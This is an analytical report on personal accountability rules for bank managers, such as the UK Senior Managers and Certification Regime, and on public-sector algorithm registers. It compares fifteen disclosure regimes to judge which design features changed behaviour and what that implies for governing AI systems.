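2. The bank writes a statement of her responsibilities. It also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that no part of the business lacks an owner.
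3. She must take "reasonable steps" to control her area effectively and keep it within the rules, including when she delegates work.
4. If the bank breaks a rule in her area and she did not take such steps, a regulator can fine or ban her.

The original law would have made her prove that she had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 Parliament changed it so that the regulator has to prove that she hadn't.

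The bank must also certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders, are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity, cover nearly everyone else.

The approval process screens candidates, but only lightly. By late 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate. In the year to September 2020, it approved 1,146 applications and firms withdrew 98. Some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, but others may have changed their minds.

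### Eight fines in nine years

Personal penalties have been rare. By July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules, which had led to eight fines, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025). Six of the eight people fined were also banned. Another 22 investigations were still open, and some further penalties were subject to appeal. These figures cover all staff, not only senior managers.

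The regime applies to about 48,000 firms, according to *FCA failing to apply powers for sanctioning misconduct under SMCR* (2023). Even if each firm had only one senior manager, the FCA would have fined at most one manager in 6,000.

The number of new cases also varies. The law firm HSF Kramer found that the FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. A later count by Ashurst, another law firm, included seven senior managers, three of them chief executives.

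In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The PRA later fined a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for not taking reasonable steps to control the business. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, that was only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

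The case most relevant to AI concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' records to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 over his preparations for the move, because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly and knew the supplier was ready. A deputy director of a benefits office who approved an untested fraud model would face no such penalty under any of the public-sector AI rules in Britain, the Netherlands, the United States or Australia.

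The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2025), which advises the FCA on behalf of customers, thinks the lack of fines, together with strong support from firms, "probably indicates" that the regime is too weak. This suspicion is reasonable, since people rarely praise rules they fear. But firms may also like the regime because it settles arguments about who is in charge.

The FCA replies that it uses the regime mainly in routine supervision. The PRA does the same. After meeting a bank, PRA supervisors increasingly write to ask which senior manager will deal with each risk they found, and in a 2019 internal survey about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Those managers can expect further questions from someone well informed, and accountability improved people's judgement in the laboratory under similar conditions. If the regime works, this questioning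 may contribute more than the fines.

### What 95% of firms said

The most quoted evidence comes from the PRA's 2020 evaluation, for which it surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers. 94% of the senior managers who replied and 96% of the firms thought the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour.

The PRA itself advises caution about the results, because it was surveying firms that it regulates. Each firm's answers came from the people or teams responsible for supporting the regime there, so they were partly assessing their own work. The question also asked about behaviour in financial institutions generally, so a manager could answer yes without having changed her own behaviour.

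The managers' specific examples are more believable than the percentages. Some firms reported better handovers between senior staff, clearer board responsibilities and better training in compliance and ethics. These are changes to internal checks, step 3 on the five-step scale. The PRA gives no example of a product or deal that a bank dropped.

Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The PRA could not confirm that the regime, introduced midway through this period, had added to the effect of its older pay rules.

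Firms must also tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, a number it calls "modest". Senior managers hold about 7,850 posts, so this is about one report for every 2,200 years of service. The low number could mean that senior managers rarely break the rules or that firms are reluctant to report them.

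The best independent figure comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body that surveyed bank staff each year. The share of employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to praise the regime, but the survey covered a changing group of banks and had no comparison group. Trust in leaders might also have recovered as the crisis receded.

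A 2019 survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, was more positive. It covered 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk". According to a lawyer's summary on Mondaq, UK Finance found less evidence of a similar change below the top level.

| Evidence | Whose word it rests on | What they reported | Main weakness |
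|---|---|---|---|
| PRA survey, 2020 | 117 senior managers and 119 firms | About 95% saw better behaviour | The regulator was asking |
| PRA data on bonuses, 2014–2018 | Firms' reports of actual cuts | Nearly 400 cuts, with no clear extra effect from the regime | Pay rules overlap with the regime |
| Banking Standards Board survey, 2016–2019 | Bank employees | 58% rising to 66% on leaders taking responsibility | No comparison group |
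| UK Finance survey, 2019 | 60 senior managers | More caution about risk | The industry surveyed itself |
| FCA review, published 2025 | People who chose to respond, mostly through a survey | 71% saw safer firms and better conduct | Responses may not be representative |

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and none of it compares firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. The regime covered banks from March 2016 but insurers only from December 2018, so a researcher could, for example, have compared the customer complaints that an independent ombudsman upheld against each group between those dates. The test would have been imperfect, because insurers already had lighter rules for senior managers and because complaints about banks and insurers rise and fall for different reasons, but it would not have relied on managers' own reports.

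### Better records and more lawyers

Academic lawyers have been less impressed than the industry. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, analysed the regime's design and application and concluded that it could do a great deal to improve banking culture, but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding it back. Her paper is a legal argument about the regime's potential and doesn't measure what managers do.

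*Accountability in UK Financial Services*, by Hickman and Brener, draws on interviews with senior people in the industry about what had changed since the UK's accountability regime began in 2016. Some said they had seen more professionalism, more careful decisions and clearer records of how managers reached them. Others described managers who "lawyer up", avoid risk and concentrate on protecting themselves. The interviewees disagreed about whether the small number of penalties meant the regime was failing.

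Both effects could have the same cause. A manager who expects to justify a decision later has reason to think harder about it, but also to collect documents that make it look defensible. An invented example shows why managers often prioritise the documents.

The chief operating officer doubts whether the credit-limit model is ready. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it will go badly wrong and a regulator will ban her, which would cost her £1 million in earnings. Her expected loss is £10,000. Delaying the launch until the model is fixed would remove the risk but cost her £20,000 of her bonus, so she doesn't delay. She would delay only if she thought the chance of a ban was above 2%.

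Suppose she can also order a file of legal opinions and consultants' reports that halves the chance of a ban. It would cost the bank £50,000 and her nothing, so she orders it. With the file, a delay is worth it to her only if the original chance of a ban was above 4%. The file protects her and makes her less likely to delay, but it doesn't help the customers whose limits the model gets wrong.

The example assumes that the file contains nothing she didn't know. If the consultants test the model and find the fault, spending the same £50,000 could prevent the harm. Regulators can encourage this kind of testing by asking managers what a report led them to change.

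Defensive behaviour isn't always bad. Banks took too many risks before 2008, and personal accountability was partly meant to make managers more cautious. Caution becomes harmful when it stops a useful system, or when managers spend their effort on avoiding blame. A minority of respondents to the FCA worried that managers would work in silos and protect themselves, although most thought personal accountability was compatible with the board's shared responsibility.

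Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought the regime had barely affected recruitment. They did report that personal liability makes some candidates hesitate, especially over part-time board seats.

### Pay in Australia, prison in America

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime in July 2018, starting with the four largest banks. Like the British regime, it required a written statement of each executive's responsibilities, but it relied less on personal fines. Banks had to hold back part of executives' bonuses for at least four years and cut the bonuses of those who failed in their duties, and the regulator could disqualify people. The wider Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in 2024.

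According to *Banking on cultural change*, early reviews in Australia and Britain found that rules holding managers personally responsible gave decision makers confidence and made them think about the ethics of their choices. Hickman and Brener also report some cultural change in Australia and complaints in Britain about paperwork and fear, though these findings are mostly impressions.

The Westpac case shows how hard it is to attribute what happens to executives to accountability rules. In November 2019 Australia's financial crime agency accused the bank of more than 23 million breaches of anti-money-laundering law, and the chief executive resigned within a week because of the scandal. The bank regulator later opened an investigation under the accountability regime and closed it in 2021 without taking action.

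After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company certify that the accounts are accurate as far as they know. An executive who signs a certificate knowing it is false faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

Researchers could test the act's effect using company accounts. The accounting scholars Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies' use of accounting judgements to flatter their profits had grown from 1987 until the act, then fell significantly. But managers became more likely to change the business itself to improve the year's figures, for example by cutting spending on research or advertising.

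That is evidence that executives changed their decisions, but also that they replaced dubious estimates with cuts to spending such as advertising. An executive who certifies accounts has more to fear from a dubious estimate than from a smaller advertising budget, which is an ordinary business choice. The study can't isolate the certificate's effect because the act also overhauled auditing for all listed companies at once, and Enron's collapse had frightened executives and auditors.

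Prosecutors have also struggled to imprison top executives under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under it. Five of the company's former finance chiefs admitted taking part in an accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. If a certificate covers only what an executive knows, the executive still has a reason not to find out about problems. Britain's "reasonable steps" test deals with this better, because failing to find out can itself be a breach.

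### Halving the burden

Britain is now cutting the regime back. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out an aim, shared with the regulators, to halve its administrative burden. The government will remove the annual certificates for less senior staff from the law. It will also let the regulators accept notification instead of prior approval for some senior posts, and decide what statements of responsibilities must contain. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which makes these changes, had reached the House of Commons by November.

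In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects this and related changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps, including those whose appointments a firm only has to notify to the regulator.

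The case for dropping the certificates is fairly strong. Firms with many certified staff said they carry out thousands of assessments a year without clear benefit, and several told the government that the certificate had become a formality. But these firms would save money if the certificates were dropped, and few respondents represent customers. The FCA accepts that less oversight could leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* are more worried about firms appointing some managers without approval.

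The reforms will also make the regime harder to evaluate. For most staff, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal. They currently also report suspensions, pay cuts and ordinary written warnings, so reported misconduct would fall even if behaviour did not improve.

### Who answers for a bank's AI?

Banks already have something like a private algorithm register. Under PRA principles that took effect in May 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must keep a full inventory of their models, including AI models, and make a senior manager responsible for the risks. The PRA also asks banks to consider treating important rule-based tools the same way, which would cover the sort of points table that the American definition of AI leaves out.

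The public can't see these inventories, so they don't help a customer whose credit limit has dropped. But supervisors can demand them and question the manager responsible, who risks a penalty if the inventory is badly wrong. No government AI register has all three of these features.

It is less clear that banks have made one person accountable for AI. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of those using AI had someone accountable for their overall approach to it. But firms often split responsibility for particular uses, and most named three or more accountable people or bodies. The 2013 commission had warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Nearly half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because a supplier had built it.

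A senior manager can't easily show that she took reasonable steps to control something she doesn't understand. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, examined this problem. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that no respondent to the review wanted to change the accountability model. The review still found that the model comes under strain as AI systems become more independent. The hardest case is a system that acts within set limits while people monitor it, because it is clear who is accountable but hard to prove that anyone had meaningful control.

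Suppose a bank's credit-limit model makes 10,000 changes a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 70 full-time staff, and would remove most of the reason for using the model. The bank will check a sample instead. If its staff check 200 changes a day and the model makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000, they will find a mistake about once every five days, while the model makes ten a day. Whether sampling counts as taking reasonable steps depends on what happens after staff find a mistake, including whether anyone can switch the model off.

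Parliament's Treasury Committee and the Mills Review both want regulators to explain what "reasonable steps" means for AI. Regulators had issued little guidance by November 2026, when the lawyer David Rundle argued that the FCA's findings on good practice in AI did little to clarify what it expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026).

Managers can fairly expect to know the standard before a regulator punishes them for missing it. Yet some people the PRA consulted in 2020 feared that more guidance would discourage senior managers from using their judgement, and the experiments with civil servants gave tentative evidence that people try harder when standards are vaguer. With a detailed checklist, managers would also know exactly which documents to keep to defend themselves. Worked examples of inadequate steps, such as launching a model without a way to switch it off, would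 give managers fair warning without giving them a list to complete in place of using their judgement.

### Officials with nothing to pay

British civil servants who run major government projects have a similar title without the same liability. Each project has a senior responsible owner, whose published appointment letter sets out the job and how much time it should take. Since 2014 these owners have answered questions from parliamentary committees directly. They can be embarrassed in public, and their careers may suffer, but no regulator can fine them or ban them from public service.

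Accountable officials also move on. Universal Credit, which merged six British benefits into one, went through several leaders between mid-2012 and mid-2013, when the project was in serious trouble. If a project takes eight years and each accountable official stays for two, the one who explains a failure to Parliament may be the fourth to hold the post and may never have met the official who chose the design.

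In finance, leaving doesn't end a manager's liability. The PRA fined both the TSB and the Wyelands executives after they had left. Bank managers therefore have a reason to care about what happens after they leave, and to write down what they know when they hand over. That may be why firms in the PRA survey mentioned better handovers. The owner of a government fraud model and Australia's accountable officials have no such reason.

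Copying the fines in government would be difficult. Civil servants earn far less than bank executives, so the risk of a fine might put off good candidates, even though it hasn't in banking. Departments could copy the handover more easily. An outgoing owner could sign a short note listing each model's known faults, and the successor could accept them or order repairs. Auditors would then know which faults each owner had known about.

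### Scapegoats and spare names

Naming a person can also give an organisation somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. A junior investigator at the benefits office who had three minutes to review each fraud score would be an example.

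TSB's chief information officer was the only individual regulators fined over the 2018 failure, although the board had approved the launch. They also fined the bank £48.65 million. Supervising the supplier was his job, and he was senior enough to object to the launch. British regulators insist on approving people near the top because punishment looks fair when the person had both the duty and the power to act.

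Firms still have a reason to give responsibilities to less powerful managers. In 2025 the Consumer Panel warned about a proposal to let one catch-all category of senior manager hold responsibilities that the rules require firms to assign. It wrote that firms might "keep a few" such managers so that more powerful colleagues could avoid those duties. The FCA adopted the change, which took effect in July 2026.

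Defenders of the regime can point to several protections. Catch-all managers have the same personal duty as other senior managers, the responsibility map shows supervisors who is responsible for what, and a manager who delegates must take reasonable steps to check the work. These protections depend on a supervisor reading the map and asking why a particular name is on it. Reducing the number of senior managers could also leave those who remain with more than one person can realistically control, as some who responded to the government warned.

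## Which design features went with real change?

British bank supervisors can question a named manager about almost anything in her area, but most of the evidence that managers now decide differently comes from the managers themselves. The evidence of change is stronger for a few disclosure laws that don't name an accountable individual. Under those laws, organisations don't decide for themselves whether they must report, and the published figures mean the same thing in every organisation.

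The table compares fifteen regimes. The "Hiding costs more" column shows whether the expected penalty for hiding something exceeds the cost of disclosing it honestly. The last column gives the highest reported step on the five-step scale, even where the rule may not have caused the change. For rules unrelated to AI, step 4 means a changed decision about the conduct in question, such as pay. A dash means the question doesn't apply. The EU's AI database and the American laws on frontier models are too new to include.

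| Regime | Who decides scope | Anyone look for gaps? | Permission or access at stake? | Comparable outcome? | Known user who acts? | Hiding costs more? | Named person can stop it? | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm register | Public body | Seldom | No | No | Seldom | No | Nobody named | Perhaps 3 |
| British transparency records | Department | Little | No | No | None known | No | Unclear | 1 |
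| US AI inventories and stop-use rule | Agency | Auditors, sometimes | Yes, on paper | No | Auditors | No | Partly | 4, cause unclear |
| Australian statements and officials | Agency | Only for statements | Only since December 2025 | No | None known | No | Not by default | 2 |
| New York hiring audits | Employer | Only after complaints | Yes, on paper | Yes, but unreliable | Seldom | Not for a bad result | Nobody named | 4, one employer |
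| California's state inventory | Agency | Journalists | No | No | Journalists | No | Nobody named | 2 |
| China's chatbot filings | Regulator | Regulator, app stores | Yes | Yes, but secret | Regulator | Yes | Unclear | 4 |
| US lobbying register | Lobbyist | No | No | No | Researchers | No | – | 2 |
| EU lobbying register | EU institutions | Little | Yes, for senior meetings | No | Campaigners | Only if access matters | – | 2 |
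| US tap-water reports | Law | State has the data | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably | – | 5 |
| US mine safety in company accounts | Law | Data already public | No | Yes | Investors | Probably | – | 5 |
| OSHA press releases | Regulator | – | No | Yes | Unions, customers | – | – | 5 |
| British pay-gap reports | Law | Regulator | No | Yes | Press, workers | Probably | – | 4 |
| US clinical trial results | Law | Researchers | Only for new drugs | Yes | Researchers, regulator | Only for new drugs | – | 2 |
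| British senior managers regime | Regulator | Supervisors | Yes, for the job | No | Supervisors | Unclear | Usually | 3, self-reported |

### Comparable results, and an outsider who sets the scope

Four of these regimes have studies with a credible comparison group: tap water, mine safety, OSHA's press releases and the British pay gap. Conduct changed in all four. Each regime publishes a number or an inspector's finding, which an organisation can't soften with careful wording. Organisations also can't easily argue that they fall outside the rule, because a law defines who must report or a regulator picks the case.

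No public AI register has both features. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from 17 registers and catalogues of government AI. All 17 give each system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the French and American ones cover external evaluation, and only the American one covers appeals. If two benefits offices had to report the share of stopped payments that tribunals restored, readers could easily see a difference between, say, 4% and 19%.

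Hospital report cards are the best counterexample. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons in the early 1990s, so the figures looked comparable and the states decided who was covered. But *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites studies in which few patients knew of the cards or used them. One analysis found that surgeons operated more on healthier patients, who are less likely to die and raise the published death rates. Critics also thought the rates did not adjust enough for how ill the patients were.

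Comparable results make change easier to measure, and perhaps more likely. An algorithm register that lacks them could be improving decisions without any researcher being able to show it. All four successful laws combine comparable results with an outsider who sets the scope, so the studies can't separate the effects of these two features.

Some evidence also suggests that organisations often leave themselves out of scope when they decide for themselves whether a rule applies. California's first inventory was empty, and most of the New York employers that answered researchers said the hiring law didn't apply to them. But an outsider can also set the scope badly, as Parliament did with Britain's lobbying register.

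### Permission that depends on the filing

Of all the AI regimes, China's chatbot rule has the clearest effect on launches, since several companies opened their products on the same day. Results from drug regulation also suggest real change. Trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs posted results far more often than other trials under the same law, though drug companies are also better staffed to post them.

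American banks have had to publish whom they give mortgages to since 1975, and regulators consider a bank's lending record when it applies to merge with another. Fung and colleagues cite research that banks tended to lend more to poorer communities before applying. Permission to merge depends on what the published data show, whereas most conditions for launching an AI system require only that a register entry exists. A government could copy the banking rule by making a benefits office's next software budget depend on its record on appeals.

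Conditions of this kind fail when the gatekeeper doesn't look at the filing or doesn't want to refuse. Under the EU's lobbying register, a company gets its meeting whether its entry is careful or absurd. In the US, OMB gave extensions to nine in ten of the AI uses subject to its first stop-use deadline.

### Somebody who looks for gaps

Searching finds systems that voluntary reporting misses. The taskforce at the Dutch business agency and the state auditors in New York both found far more systems than anyone had reported.

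Das and Guha matched national registers against a European catalogue of government technology. They confirmed a counterpart in the Dutch register for only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch entries, in the British records for six of 135 British entries, and in the Norwegian register for 48 of 65 Norwegian entries. These figures don't measure coverage, because an unmatched entry may be registered under another name or describe a trial that has ended. An inspector could still ask about the unmatched entries.

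Clinical trials are the counterexample. Anyone could see which results were overdue, and many stayed missing because the regulator fined nobody.

### A reader with leverage, and a penalty

OSHA's publicity improved workplaces where unions were strong but not where they were weak, which is good evidence that having a capable reader of the disclosures matters. Such a reader isn't always necessary, though, judging by the tap-water study, in which suppliers improved about equally whatever sort of county they served.

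Watchdogs and oversight bodies are probably the readers of algorithm registers with the most leverage, and Nieuwenhuizen found that neither group considered the Dutch entries useful. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked some readers of this kind, staff from a municipal ombudsman and two campaign groups, to map how a Dutch city uses Avola, the rule engine for welfare claims, starting from its register entry. The entry recorded that the city had assessed the tool's effects on privacy and human rights, but not when it did so, who took part or what they found. One ombudsman employee thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The study involved only eight people and one tool, though the participants were unusually well qualified to read the entry.

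The evidence on penalties is thinner, because hardly any regime changed only the penalty. Congress came closest in 2007, when it increased both the penalties and the duties for lobbyists. Many then left the register, and hardly anyone would look for lobbyists who weren't on it. A legal duty isn't enough either. French law requires agencies to list their main decision-making algorithms, but according to Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*, they were struggling to comply in 2021, partly for lack of guidance.

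### Does a register need an official, or an official a register?

The evidence is weakest for naming a person who can stop a system. Bankers speak well of the British regime, but no study compares them with managers outside it. None of the four best-evidenced laws relied on such a person. In New South Wales, all ten agencies that auditors examined had decided who was responsible for AI, but only five had adapted their risk management.

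No government has introduced registers in some places and named officials in others and compared the results, so any judgement about whether one adds to the other rests partly on reasoning. A register should help officials by showing them which AI systems they are accountable for. When auditors asked Australia's Tax Office what AI it used, it left some out, and no official could have answered for what was missing.

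Naming an accountable official should make a register more useful, because its readers would have someone to question. The Dutch register gives a claimant who doubts an entry only a contact address.

A register and officials with the power to refuse a system may achieve little if the information is poor, as in the city that de Troya and colleagues studied. The city had a register, and municipal staff said that aldermen, the senior local politicians who commission such systems, rely on risk assessments to approve or reject them before launch. But in the human-rights assessment of Avola, the answer to a question about error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An alderman relying on that assessment could reject the system but had no error rate on which to base the decision. The researchers read the assessment and found no evidence of rights violations.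 They attribute the missing detail to a lack of expertise or resources.

Registers and named officials probably do more together than either does alone, but only if the register contains facts that the official would have to explain and somebody asks about them. A government could test this at low cost by adding a named owner to a random half of its register entries, then checking a year later which systems staff had retested.

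### An older ranking of disclosure laws

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who wrote *Full Disclosure*, had already tried a similar comparison with Elena Fagotto. They rated eight American laws by how far each had changed behaviour in the direction lawmakers intended. The ratings appeared in a working paper (Fung and colleagues, 2004) and then in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006).

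| Rating | Laws |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company accounts, Los Angeles restaurant grades, mortgage lending reports |
| Moderately effective | Nutrition labels, toxic releases, workplace chemical hazards |
| Ineffective | Hospital report cards, notice of plant closures |

Their explanation is that information must become part of the everyday decisions of both readers and disclosers. Readers have to find it useful, convenient and comprehensible when they choose, and disclosers have to notice readers' response and care about it. Both groups' resulting actions must also further the law's purpose. Notice of plant closures failed because 60 days' warning didn't give workers another job to go to. A Transparency Policy Project policy brief on 15 systems also reported a similar mix of success and failure.

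The cases only partly fit this account. Investors in mines and unions near OSHA's inspections behave as it predicts, but the water suppliers don't, and some of the eight laws don't fit either. Most workers struggled with the data sheets on hazardous chemicals, and in an evaluation of 150 sheets, only 11% were accurate in all four areas checked. Yet in one survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Manufacturers also promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. The account allows for companies that act in anticipation, but such cases weaken its claim that readers must first take up the information.

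Two of the three top ratings also look less secure now. Ho and colleagues showed that the fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles was part of a regional decline, and they note that the team's case for restaurant grades rested entirely on the study they overturned. The findings on inspection scores and diners' choices still stand, so "moderately effective" may be a fairer rating. In mortgage lending, research in the team's own review found that most of the growth in loans to minorities came from lenders not covered by the law that gave the disclosures their force. Low interest rates and a strong economy also helped.

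The team's later paper, *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), advises governments to look for other tools when there is no agreed measure, when they can't communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks capacity. This advice counts against algorithm registers, because government AI has no agreed measure yet and most registers have little capacity for checking.

### What reformers now recommend

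*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a study for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, agrees with the cases on legal duties, attributing under-reporting in algorithm registers partly to a lack of such duties and sanctions. It suggests grants, tax benefits and public recognition for organisations that keep their entries current. It also recommends that governments measure success, but its proposed indicators include the number of registered algorithms, site visits and subscribers, all of which could rise without a change to any system.

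A 2025 survey of 34 registers in the EU, by Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana, comes closer to identifying the features that worked. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), the survey recommends mandatory central registration that includes systems still in development, and an explanation for every field an organisation leaves empty. Requiring these explanations would make it harder to publish a Dutch entry with no information about risks.

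Reformers disagree about when AI systems should be registered. A 2025 proposal for a German national register would list only systems already in use, because its author had found that just a quarter of the entries in an existing German catalogue were operational. A list full of plans hides which systems are running, but a field for each system's status would solve that with little extra work. A register that opens only after launch can't be a condition of launch, and the experiments on accountability suggest that people examine a decision more honestly before they make it.

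Mostly absent from these proposals is a figure for results, the feature that the best-evidenced laws share.

### What stronger rules cost

Staff time is the most predictable cost of checking a register. Suppose an inspector needs a day to compare one Dutch register entry with the files behind it. Checking all 1,450 entries would take seven full-time inspectors about a year, while checking a random tenth would take one inspector less than a year. Finding unlisted systems takes much more work, because somebody has to search inside each organisation. The Tax Office audit, which did some of this, cost about A$893,000.

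Longer forms also take more time to complete, and organisations respond by leaving fields empty. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, but agencies fill in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's covers five, all of which are filled in. A short form that includes one precise figure would probably work better than either.

A benefits office that had to publish the share of its stopped payments that tribunals restore could improve the figure by treating claimants better, but it could also do so by making appeals harder. The surgeons who turned to healthier patients had a similar choice. The office would therefore also need to publish a second figure, such as the number of people who appeal.

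Security limits what some bodies can publish. Peljto and colleagues note that EU law partly addresses this by registering systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section of its database. Authorities can read these records but nobody else can, even though these are the areas where people have most reason to worry.

Strict rules can also block useful systems. Suppose public bodies propose 100 systems, ten of which would do serious harm. A launch check might stop eight of those ten and wrongly block nine of the other 90. The check might still be worthwhile if a harmful system can do as much damage as California's fraud scores, which held up about 600,000 legitimate claims. Nobody has counted the useful systems that AI rules have deterred, and registers don't record them, just as they don't record the harmful systems that managers quietly dropped.

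### Why the order could be wrong

Fifteen regimes are too few to separate the effects of seven features, which could combine in 128 ways even if each were simply present or absent. Many entries in the table are also judgements that another reader might change, especially on whether an organisation loses more by hiding than by being honest, since nobody publishes organisations' estimates of their own legal risk. Leuz and Wysocki (2016), reviewing research on financial disclosure, count quantifying the costs and benefits of such rules among the field's main difficulties, even though company accounts are far more uniform than AI registers.

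The regimes researchers study are not a fair sample either. Fung and colleagues picked their eight laws partly because they were mature, had strong public mandates and had already attracted a lot of research. Economists rarely study a register that a city opened and then neglected. Reports of success also spread further than corrections, and restaurant grades had spread widely before anyone rechecked the hospital records.

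Political will may explain much of the rest. Governments tend to write strict rules when they already mean to act, often after a scandal, and they then also hire inspectors, bring cases and attract press coverage. Britain made bankers personally accountable while it was also tightening their pay rules, and China was determined to control chatbot output before it designed a filing system. A government that adopted the same rules without that determination should expect a smaller effect.
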